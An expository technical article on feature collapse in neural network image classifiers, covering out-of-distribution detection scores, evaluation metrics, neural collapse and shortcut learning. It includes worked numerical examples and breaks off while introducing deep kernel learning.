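# Feature collapse in neural network classifiers trained with softmax and cross-entropy

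## Classifiers, features and inputs unlike the training data

Neural network classifiers can fail by mapping an input unlike their training data to the same features, or internal numbers, as a familiar input. This is called feature collapse. Researchers who work on uncertainty in machine learning study it because the network computes both its answer and its confidence from those features alone. Most of this research is on image classification and uses a few public image datasets.

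CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its ten classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of images of digits from house-number signs in Google Street View. If a network trained on CIFAR-10 is given an SVHN image of a 7, none of its ten classes fits. But the network has no output for "none of these", so it returns ten probabilities that add up to one, and the largest belongs to, say, the truck class. That probability may be 0.3, which gives a user some warning, but it may also be 0.99.

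### From image to probabilities

The feature extractor, f, is everything in the network before the last linear layer. It takes an image x and returns a list of numbers, the features z = f(x). In ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network common in this research, x is 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) and z is 512 numbers.

The last linear layer then computes one score per class. It holds a weight matrix W, with a row for each class, and a vector of offsets b, and its output is the list of logits s = Wz + b. The softmax function turns the K logits into K probabilities:

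p_c = exp(s_c) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes them sum to one.

Suppose a classifier has three classes (cat, dog and ship) and represents an image by two features, z = (2, 1). The rows of W are (1, 1) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (1, −2) for ship, and all offsets are zero. The logits are therefore 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts cat with a softmax confidence (the largest class probability) of 0.844.

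The cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, measures how wrong such an output is, where y is the correct class and log is the natural logarithm. If the image shows a cat, the loss is −log 0.844 = 0.17. If it shows a dog, the loss is 2.17, and if it shows a ship, the loss is 3.17. Training adjusts W, b and every weight inside f together, in small steps, to lower the average loss over the training images.

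The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −97, −99 and −100 give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0, so a confidence of 0.844 shows that cat scored higher than dog and ship, but not whether cat describes the image well. The logits depend on the image only through the features z that f produces, so two images with equal features get equal logits and equal probabilities, however different they look to a person.

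### Two reasons to be unsure

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For a CIFAR-10 network, the CIFAR-10 test images are in-distribution and house numbers are OOD. Some researchers define OOD by labels instead. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) treats an input as OOD when no training label fits it. House numbers are OOD under both definitions, but a badly blurred photo of a dog is OOD only under the first, because its source has changed but the label "dog" still fits it.

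A classifier's output can be uncertain because the input is OOD or because it is ambiguous. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A pen stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, because the classes overlap there and more examples of the same kind would not settle the label. A picture of a shirt should produce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, explain that adding an image to the training set and updating the model reduces epistemic uncertainty about that image but not aleatoric uncertainty.

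The division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is not sharp. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls it a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the researcher's choice of model and inputs. For example, *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) observes that some cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are indistinguishable at 32 by 32 pixels. That ambiguity is irreducible for anyone who has only the small image, but a sharper photograph would remove it.

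### Scores that flag unfamiliar inputs

A system that scores the uncertainty of each prediction can send doubtful cases to a person before anyone acts on them. Setting those cases aside can greatly raise accuracy on the rest. Van Amersfoort and colleagues mixed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the roughly 26,000 house-number images in the SVHN test set, and counted every prediction on an SVHN image as wrong because no CIFAR-10 class fits a house number. Even a classifier that makes no errors on CIFAR-10 gets only about 28% of this mixture correct unless a score is used to filter out the SVHN images.

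The usual baseline is softmax confidence: the lower it is, the more suspicious the input. A close relative is the entropy of the probabilities,

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_K log p_K),

which takes all the classes into account. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when the classes are level. In the cat example H is 0.52, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

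Softmax confidence and entropy can mislead because they respond to ambiguity as readily as to unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues showed this with Dirty-MNIST, a version of MNIST with added digits that have several plausible labels. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For the out-of-distribution (OOD) set, clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, entropy was arbitrary, and networks trained on the same data could give the same shirt low, high or intermediate values.

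Feature density bypasses the probabilities. After training, an engineer runs the training images through f, fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and spread) to the features of each class, and adds the Gaussians up, each with a weight π_c equal to the share of training images in that class:

q(z) = π_1 N(z; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ_c is the covariance of the class's features, which describes their spread. The score for a new input is −log q(z), so rare features score high. Mukhoti and colleagues use one Gaussian per class. Pearce and colleagues use the same number of Gaussians but don't tie each one to a class.

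Suppose the cat example has a third feature to which W gives zero weight for every class, and that among training cats this feature varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An image with features (2, 1, 8) then has the same logits as one with features (2, 1, 0), and so the same confidence of 0.844, but its density under the cat Gaussian is lower by a factor of e^32, or about 80 trillion. Pearce and colleagues explain that softmax confidence and entropy flag an OOD input only if its features lie closer to a boundary between classes than those of nearly all the training data. Feature density flags it wherever its features lie outside the training clusters.

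That is a much weaker condition, but it is still a condition on z. If f gives the house number the features of a typical truck, its feature density will be as high as a typical truck's.

### Measuring detection

How often a score catches OOD inputs depends on the threshold, so researchers report AUROC, which doesn't require one. AUROC is the probability that the score rates a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other common metric, FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower values are better.

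In a hypothetical test, 16 of 20 CIFAR-10 images have a softmax confidence of 0.99, three have 0.80 and one has 0.40. Of 10 house numbers, two have 0.90, three have 0.60 and five have 0.30. Pairing each CIFAR-10 image with each house number gives 20 × 10 = 200 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction in which the CIFAR-10 image has the higher confidence. The two house numbers at 0.90 fall below 16 CIFAR-10 images each, the three at 0.60 below 19 each, and the five at 0.30 below all 20. That makes 32 + 57 + 100 = 189 pairs, so the AUROC is 189/200, or 0.945. Accepting 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, or 19 of the 20, requires a threshold of 0.80. Two of the ten house numbers exceed it, so FPR@95 is 20%.

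If one of the three CIFAR-10 images at 0.80 drops to 0.55, the AUROC falls only slightly, to 0.93. But the threshold must also drop to 0.55 to keep 19 CIFAR-10 images, which lets five house numbers through and raises FPR@95 to 50%. Papers tend to report both metrics because a few low-scoring in-distribution images can sharply raise FPR@95 while barely changing the AUROC.

Real detectors show the same divergence. The figures below are for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, averaged over three training runs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park et al., 2026) reproduces them from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator. Distance to class Gaussians is closely related to feature density, and the nearest-neighbour score measures how far z lies from the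 closest training features. CIFAR-100, the second OOD set, has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 different classes.

| Score | Computed from | AUROC, SVHN | FPR@95, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR@95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | probabilities | 0.915 | 25.8% | 0.872 | 53.1% |
| Energy | logits | 0.918 | 35.1% | 0.864 | 66.6% |
| Distance to class Gaussians | features | 0.912 | 26.0% | 0.836 | 52.8% |
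| Distance to nearest neighbours | features | 0.927 | 22.6% | 0.897 | 37.6% |

On house numbers, the energy score has a marginally better AUROC than softmax confidence but a clearly worse FPR@95. With softmax confidence, a threshold that keeps 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also lets through about a quarter of the house numbers.

CIFAR-100 is harder throughout, because its pictures resemble those of CIFAR-10 much more than the house numbers in SVHN do. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) accordingly classes it as near-OOD for CIFAR-10, along with Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of everyday objects). The far-OOD group contains MNIST, SVHN, Textures (pictures of surface patterns) and Places365 (scenes). These datasets can overlap with the training classes, and the benchmark excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that duplicate CIFAR images.

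High scores on these sets can be misleading when the detector was trained on OOD examples. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear detector to the features of CIFAR-100 networks. Its average AUROC was 0.945 when it had trained on other images from the OOD dataset used in the test, but 0.747 when that whole dataset was new to it. A score that uses no OOD data reached 0.808. The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Softmax confidence, entropy and feature density are not fitted to OOD examples, so this objection does not apply to them.

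### The puzzle

Softmax confidence can help detect images unlike the training data, such as house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10, even though the cross-entropy loss is computed only on training images. Pearce and colleagues found AUROC values from 0.75 to 0.99 for this score across datasets and network designs, compared with 0.5 for an uninformative score. Ordinary training evidently makes networks respond differently to most unfamiliar images, but not to all of them. On house numbers, the distance to class Gaussians, which is computed directly from the features, does no better than softmax confidence.

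One explanation for these images is that f places the house number among the trucks, so the difference between them is already lost in z. Van Amersfoort and colleagues named this effect "feature collapse" in 2020, in the paper that proposed DUQ, a classifier that measures uncertainty as distance from class centres. The rival explanation is extrapolation, in which the house number's features lie away from those of every training image, in a region where the softmax is confident anyway. A better score computed from the same z would catch the mistake under extrapolation, but no score computed from z can catch it if the features coincide. This leaves open why a network that classifies about 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly would erase the difference between a truck and a 7, and how many of its confident mistakes arise this way.

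## What counts as feature collapse and what does not

Researchers use "feature collapse" for two different conditions. In exact collapse, an OOD input x and an in-distribution input x′ have identical features, so f(x) = f(x′). Distributional collapse, or feature overlap, concerns populations of inputs rather than a single pair. The features of in-distribution images follow a distribution p_in(z), those of OOD images follow another, p_out(z), and the two share regions of feature space. The overlap is usually partial, but it is complete if p_in and p_out are the same distribution.

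Two inputs with the same feature vector count as exact collapse only if one is OOD and the other is familiar, because some collisions are unavoidable. With 8 bits per pixel value, there are 2^24,576 possible CIFAR images. With 32 bits for each of ResNet-18's 512 features, there are at most 2^16,384 feature vectors. On average, at least 2^8,192 images therefore share each feature vector, though nearly all of them look like static. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) defines feature collapse as distinct inputs having identical feature vectors, without mentioning OOD inputs. Taken literally, this definition applies to every ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

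Exact equality is also too strict a test in practice, since two real photographs will hardly ever produce exactly the same 512 feature values. Perhaps for this reason, authors shift between definitions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues initially used the term for OOD data that map to in-distribution representations, and a page later for any set of inputs with the same features. In their next paper on the subject, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), OOD points land close to familiar ones in the introduction and at the same location in the method section. Pearce and colleagues define feature overlap as a training input and an OOD input mapping to one point, but they measure it by how far the AUROC of feature density falls short of 1, which is a property of whole distributions.

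The strongest claims about feature collapse hold only under its strictest definition. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) describes out-of-distribution inputs collapsing onto in-distribution features and concludes that this makes detection from high-level representations impossible. That follows if the overlap is complete, but partial overlap only limits detection, by an amount that can be calculated.

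### What no score can recover

Take any score that depends on the features alone, S(x) = g(f(x)), where g is any function at all. If f(x) = f(x′), then

S(x) = g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)) = S(x′)

and the score cannot separate the two inputs. Here g can be softmax confidence, entropy, feature density or the distance to the nearest neighbours. It can even be a large neural network that an engineer has trained on labelled OOD examples. Combining scores does not help either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that detectors that use both features and logits have nothing reliable to go on when the features are indistinguishable.

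The proof does not cover scores that use other information, such as the raw image, an earlier layer or a second network with a different f. Jimenez and Katzfuss, for example, attach their uncertainty model to an intermediate layer where, they argue, the collapse has not yet happened.

For distributional collapse, the same argument puts a ceiling on the AUROC. Suppose that a share q of OOD inputs have features with exactly the same distribution as in-distribution features, and that the rest are perfectly separable. Draw one OOD input and one in-distribution input at random. With probability 1 − q the OOD input is separable, and the best possible score always ranks it as the more unusual. With probability q the two scores are independent draws from one distribution, so the OOD input comes out ahead half the time (counting a tie as half). Therefore

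best AUROC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

With q = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.90. FPR@95 has a corresponding floor, because a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs also accepts 95% of the overlapping OOD inputs. For q = 0.2, the floor is 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

The formula also gives an upper limit on q. If a score computed from z has an AUROC of A, then q is at most 2(1 − A). In the benchmark figures for CIFAR-10 networks, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.927 on house numbers, so at most 14.6% of house numbers can have features distributed like those of CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100 images its AUROC was 0.897, so the limit is 20.6%. The true shares could be much smaller, since a better function of the same features might separate the datasets more fully.

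This ceiling assumes that the overlapping inputs are spread over the classes in the same proportions as the training data. Suppose instead that every house number has the features of a truck. A score that rates the truck region as most unusual always ranks house numbers above the other nine classes but does no better than chance at separating house numbers from trucks. Because trucks are a tenth of CIFAR-10, its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but it also flags every truck as OOD. A detector fitted to OOD examples can therefore have a high AUROC even when every OOD input collapses onto one class.

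### The histogram test

Mukhoti and colleagues propose a check for feature collapse in the appendix of their paper on Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), their feature-density method. They plot one histogram of feature density for in-distribution inputs and another for OOD inputs. Under collapse, some OOD features coincide with in-distribution features and have the same density, so the histograms must overlap. If the histograms don't overlap, there is no collapse. This reasoning is valid for any score computed from z.

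They apply it to their Dirty-MNIST networks, again with clothing images as OOD inputs. For a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input, they see no overlap and conclude that there is no collapse. The AUROC of its feature density is 0.9991, so about one pair in 1,100 is in the wrong order and the histograms must overlap slightly. But the formula above then allows at most 0.18% of the clothing images to share the digits' feature distribution, so the conclusion holds for practical purposes, though only for clothing. Other kinds of OOD images could still have features like those of the digits.

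Overlapping density histograms are much weaker evidence of collapse, as Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Density reduces hundreds of numbers to one, so very different feature vectors can have the same density. Suppose that one feature takes values near −3 for half of the training cats and near +3 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each. A single Gaussian fitted to all the cats has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.04. Its density at 0, where there are no cats, is 1.6 times its density at 3. An OOD input with the value 0 therefore has a higher density than a typical cat, although it is six within-group standard deviations from the centre of either group. The density histograms would overlap, but the nearest-neighbour score would flag the input.

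LeNet, a small convolutional network, is a real example from the DDU appendix. Its density histograms overlap heavily, which the paper attributes to feature collapse. The AUROC of its feature density is 0.714, which would allow q to be as high as 57%. But its softmax entropy, which is also a function of the features, has an AUROC of 0.842, and this lowers the limit to 32%. Much of the apparent collapse in the histograms therefore comes from the density score not using information that the features contain.

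A more direct check is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of features apart. Li and colleagues use a linear classifier, which can miss nonlinear differences, so its errors also set only an upper limit on the overlap.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern in the features of training images. It appears when training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on them. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, set out its four properties:

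- The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from their common centre and as far apart in angle as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.
- Each row of the weight matrix W lines up with the mean of its class.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

Neural collapse can occur without feature collapse because none of these properties determines where an OOD input lands in feature space. Suppose every training cat has the features (1, 0), every training dog (−1, 0), and a house number (0, 0). Neural collapse is then complete, but the house number is still easy to detect as OOD.

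*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) proves something close to this picture: under neural collapse and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), inputs from OOD classes all end up at the origin. In that paper, a class counts as OOD only if the network's average output over it is uniform, so the result would not cover house numbers whose features landed among those of trucks.

Liu and Qin observed the separation in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The features of CIFAR-10 images gathered around the weight vectors of their predicted classes, and those of SVHN images stayed away. By the fiftieth pass through the training data, a score based mainly on this alignment had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.913 for softmax confidence.

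Feature collapse can also occur without neural collapse. Suppose f keeps only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional input. The cats in the training set have first coordinates between 1 and 3, the dogs have first coordinates between −3 and −1, and all second coordinates are near zero. The features of each class remain spread out, so there is no neural collapse. But the input (2, 1000) has the same feature as an ordinary cat at (2, 0). Trained networks can behave in nearly the same way. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane, and it squeezed the plane almost onto a line. A point far from both clusters ended up on top of class data in feature space.

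The terms "feature collapse" and "neural collapse" are easy to confuse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) uses "Feature Collapse" as the label for the first property of neural collapse. Jimenez and Katzfuss call the two phenomena distinct but use neural collapse to detect feature collapse. They treat a layer as collapsed if the variance within classes is less than 0.2 times the total variance. They compute that ratio from in-distribution images only, so it cannot show where the network maps OOD inputs.

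The evidence does not support treating strong neural collapse as a warning sign. Comparing the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, Harun and colleagues found that stronger neural collapse was associated with better OOD detection (a correlation of 0.77). *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports a similar link over the course of training for 15 ResNet-18 networks. That link disappears after epoch 150, so it may arise partly because barely trained networks have both weak neural collapse and poor OOD detection. However, *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the compression that comes with neural collapse makes detectors blind to simple geometric structures. The effect may well depend on the OOD data and the score, so the degree of neural collapse is a poor substitute for examining OOD features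 directly.

### Other uses of the word

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) defines dimensional collapse as a reduction in the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Complete neural collapse on ten classes leaves nine such directions out of 512. Low rank in the training features does not imply feature collapse, because an OOD input may lie outside the directions that training images occupy. For example, if every training image has zero as its third feature, an input with the features (2, 1, 8) stands out because the training features don't vary in that direction.

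Representation collapse is a failure in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels, often by learning to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image. The network can meet that goal by giving every image the same features. A classifier trained to a low cross-entropy loss cannot do this, because with constant features its loss on ten equally common classes is at least log 10, or about 2.30. The labels require the network to separate trucks from birds, but not to separate either from images outside the training classes, such as house numbers.

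*Feature Collapse* (2023) uses the term for a desirable effect, in which image patches with the same role in the task, such as two patches of grass, receive the same representation. *Domain Feature Collapse* uses information theory to describe collapse as features carrying no information about the domain, meaning the general kind of image, such as an X-ray. If that held exactly, images from inside and outside the domain would have identical feature distributions, and FPR@95 would be 95%. In the paper's main example, networks trained on medical images are shown MNIST digits and FPR@95 is 53%, so detection is poor but the collapse is only partial.

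Extrapolation, by contrast, leaves the information in z intact. In the cat, dog and ship example, an OOD input with the features (20, 10) has logits of 30, 10 and 0, and its confidence differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. But the features are nowhere near those of the training cats, and a distance or density score would flag them easily. (A theorem shows how general such extrapolation is; it belongs with the explanation of the classifier's confidence.)

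Similar confidence therefore does not show that two inputs have similar features. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them had almost the same distribution as on real trucks. No score based on confidence could separate the two groups, but the dogs' features might still differ from the trucks' in directions that the last layer ignores.

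### Hard cases

Shifting a training photo of a truck sideways by two pixels changes many pixel values but may barely change the features, as engineers want. Van Amersfoort and colleagues build this insensitivity to shifts into their own model by using convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position. The label "truck" still fits the shifted photo, so if OOD means that no training label fits, the photo is not OOD and matching the original's features is not feature collapse. If OOD means a different source, whether the photo is OOD depends on how the training images were framed. A large shift that never occurred in training would make it OOD, and matching features would then count as collapse, even though "truck" would still be the right answer.

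Whether placing a new breed of dog among the known ones counts as feature collapse depends on what the user wants to detect. For a classifier with a single class "dog", it is correct generalization. If the classes are individual breeds, it hides a class that the network has never seen. Li and colleagues argue that the user decides what counts as OOD. In their example, the training data has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A density model of individual breeds would rate a typical dog as 100 times more unusual than a typical cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other species.

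Feature collapse is easier to identify when the input belongs to a class absent from training. Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and using the distance to the class Gaussians to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. No training label fits a dog, so this overlap is feature collapse in the distributional sense.

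Random noise comes from a different source than the training data and usually fits no label, so it is OOD on either definition. Noise images with similar features are not a problem in themselves. If they all shared one feature vector far from the training data, a detector could reject them all. Noise images cause trouble when their features land among those of the training data, and some of these images may not look like pure noise to a person. Pearce and colleagues shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them and then gave it 2^27 random patterns, about 134 million. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy, but all contained traces of digits. If a person would read one as a 3, whether it is OOD depends on the definition. The experiment ranked the patterns by confidence, which cannot show whether their features landed among those of the training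 3s or beyond them.

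## What the cross-entropy loss leaves undetermined

The cross-entropy loss over N training examples is an average of N separate terms:

L = −(1/N) [log p(y_1 | x_1) + … + log p(y_N | x_N)]

Here p(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of training input x_i. Each term depends on the feature extractor f only through f(x_i), so the loss places no direct constraint on f anywhere else. For example, suppose a copy of a trained extractor gives the same features as the original on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images but returns the features of one particular truck image for every other input. The copy has the same loss as the original, although it gives every image of a house number and every new photograph of a cat the same features as that truck.

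Gradient descent would not find such a copy. A network applies the same weights to every input, so fitting the training images also determines how it maps other images, in a way that depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure. DUQ, which does not use softmax, has the same gap. Its loss pulls training features towards class centres, but van Amersfoort and colleagues note that it has no mechanism governing inputs away from the training data.

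### A two-feature example

The DUQ paper illustrates the problem with two input variables, x1 and x2, both drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x1, except that noise occasionally flips it. The best possible classifier uses only the sign of x1, so it treats the input (1, 1000) the same as (1, 0), even though 1000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean of x2.

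A linear model for this problem computes one logit, s = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and gives the positive class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is the softmax probability for two classes when the other logit is zero. If noise flips about 4% of the labels, the loss is lowest at weights of roughly (4, 0). The input (1, 1000) has a logit of 4 and a confidence of 0.982, the same as the ordinary input (1, 0). If the model's only feature is z = 4·x1, then z is also 4 for both inputs. This is exact feature collapse, and no score computed from z can detect the extreme value of x2.

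The outcome depends on how x2 behaves in the training data. Here x2 varies without affecting the label. It could instead be constant, or correlate with the label without determining it.

### An input that varies but is irrelevant

For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to w2 is (p − t)·x2, where p is the predicted probability of the positive class and t is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. Since x2 is unrelated to both x1 and the label, these gradients average to zero when w2 is zero. Any other value of w2 adds noise to the logits and raises the average loss, so training pushes w2 towards zero.

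The loss pushes w2 toward zero only weakly, however. At w2 = 0.05 the average loss is only about 0.0001 higher than at zero, because 0.05·x2 barely changes the logit of a typical training point. Chance correlations in a finite sample are therefore enough to move the weight. With 10,000 training examples, the fitted w2 is typically about 0.03 above or below zero, which gives (1, 1000) a logit of about 34 or −26. It takes about eight million examples to reduce the typical error to 0.001, so that x2 = 1000 shifts the logit by 1.

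A logit that doesn't depend on x2 at all is therefore an idealization. With a realistic sample, a sufficiently extreme value of x2 leads to extrapolation, while a less extreme one is more likely to collapse. Even at x2 = 10, ten standard deviations out, a weight of 0.03 moves the logit only from 4 to 4.3, well within the range of ordinary training points.

### An input that never varies

Suppose instead that x2 is zero in every training example. The gradient (p − t)·x2 is then always zero, so w2 keeps its initial value. If that value is 0.05, the logit at (1, 1000) is 4 + 50 = 54, and the confidence is about 4 × 10^−24 below 1. An initial value of −0.05 would give a logit of −46 and near-certainty in the opposite class. Neither case is feature collapse, since the training features lie mostly between −12 and 12 and a density score would easily flag 54 or −46.

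*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies two-layer networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It proves that if the training data lie in a linear subspace, the components of the first-layer weights perpendicular to it stay at their initial values, and small changes to an input in those directions can fool the trained network. The paper suggests smaller initial weights and weight decay as remedies.

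Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, and where the gradient is zero, nothing offsets this shrinkage. Van Amersfoort and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary settings: 200 passes in batches of 128, a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops to a fifth of its value three times, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. Applied to w2, these settings would shrink it by a factor of about two million, and the logit at (1, 1000) would be 4.00003, so weight decay replaces the wild extrapolation with collapse.

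Once a coordinate is erased, an input's features depend only on its remaining coordinates. *Heads collapse, features stay* reports that weight decay sends OOD classes to the origin. A simple analogue is the input (0, 1000), which maps to z = 0. The input (1, 1000) has the same x1 as ordinary positive examples, so it lands among them. Real training sets are rarely perfectly constant in any direction, but a set made up only of X-rays is nearly constant in many. *Domain Feature Collapse* uses information theory to argue that training discards whatever all the images share.

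### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but does not define it. Ming, Yin and Li (*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021) studied shortcuts with Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pictured against water or land. They varied r, the share of birds shown against the matching background, and trained a ResNet-18 at each setting. Some of their OOD pictures were land and water scenes from Places, which have a familiar background but belong to neither class. The others were house numbers from SVHN and scenes from iSUN and LSUN. The table gives FPR@95 for the energy score, averaged over four runs.

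| OOD pictures | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| iSUN | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| LSUN | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| SVHN | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

Detection gets worse as the correlation grows, but the correlation does not explain all of the errors. At r = 0.5 the background carries no information about the bird, yet the network accepts 60% of the land and water scenes. This rate rises by about 14 points at higher correlations, which is close to the standard deviation across runs (12 to 13 points). The predicted classes are better evidence of a shortcut. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the OOD pictures with water backgrounds as waterbirds and 80.7% of those with land backgrounds as landbirds. In a second task, the networks learned to separate grey hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where 83%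 of the grey-haired people were men. They classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

At r = 0.7, replacing softmax confidence with distance to the class Gaussians cut FPR@95 from 47.5% to 0.8% on the three ordinary OOD sets. The features therefore still distinguished those pictures from birds, but the softmax confidence did not reflect the difference. On the land and water scenes, the same change only reduced FPR@95 from 74.7% to 69.4%, as would be expected if many of these scenes had features like those of the training images. The distance score's AUROC on the scenes was 0.827, so if the distance uses only the final features z, at most about 35% of the scenes can have features that follow exactly the training distribution.

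Ming and colleagues also prove that a classifier that uses the background can assign any confidence below 1 to some inputs with no class-relevant features. The theorem does not show that such inputs are common or that their features match those of the training data. Spurious correlations remain a practical problem, and *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes them as undermining otherwise effective detectors.

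A network may rely on a shortcut even when better evidence is available. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by stacking a handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every image in one class showed a 0 above an automobile, and every image in the other showed a 1 above a truck. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the images left the distribution of logits essentially unchanged, whereas shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The photographs could be learned, since GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, classified them with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

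Shah and colleagues conclude that detectors based on logits or softmax probabilities may fail for this reason. But they measured only the outputs, so the photograph may still affect the features.

The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks once an example is classified confidently, which helps explain the preference for shortcuts. The gradient with respect to the logit has size 0.5 at a logit of 0 and 0.018 at a logit of 4. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how, after a shortcut has fitted most of the examples, little signal remains for learning the features that define the classes.

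The loss also never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the margin, which is the logit times the label (+1 or −1). For linear models on separable data, training converges in direction to the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can favour a shortcut. Its inputs have 300 coordinates. One always equals the label. Another is the shortcut, which is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The rest are noise.

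A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the perfect feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut, which is a hundredth of the squared weight. The model can use the noise coordinates to fit the tenth of the examples where the shortcut is wrong. Trained on 1,000 examples, it classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The result depends on the shortcut having a larger scale and on noise coordinates being available. Under the theorem behind it, the shortcut contributes more to the logit than the perfect feature, but the model doesn't necessarily ignore the perfect feature.

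Reliance on shortcuts can also weaken. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once there is enough data for the better predictions to justify the extra complexity, and reports the same sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that use the photograph in the stacked digit-and-photograph images.

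### Does training drive collapse or only permit it?

Cross-entropy clearly permits feature collapse. The best-known argument that training actively causes it concerns a different objective, from deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a feature extractor. A Gaussian process treats the outputs at the N training inputs as a single draw from an N-dimensional Gaussian. Its covariance matrix K has large entries for pairs of inputs with similar features, and training maximizes the log probability of the training targets y:

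log p(y) = −½ log |K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant

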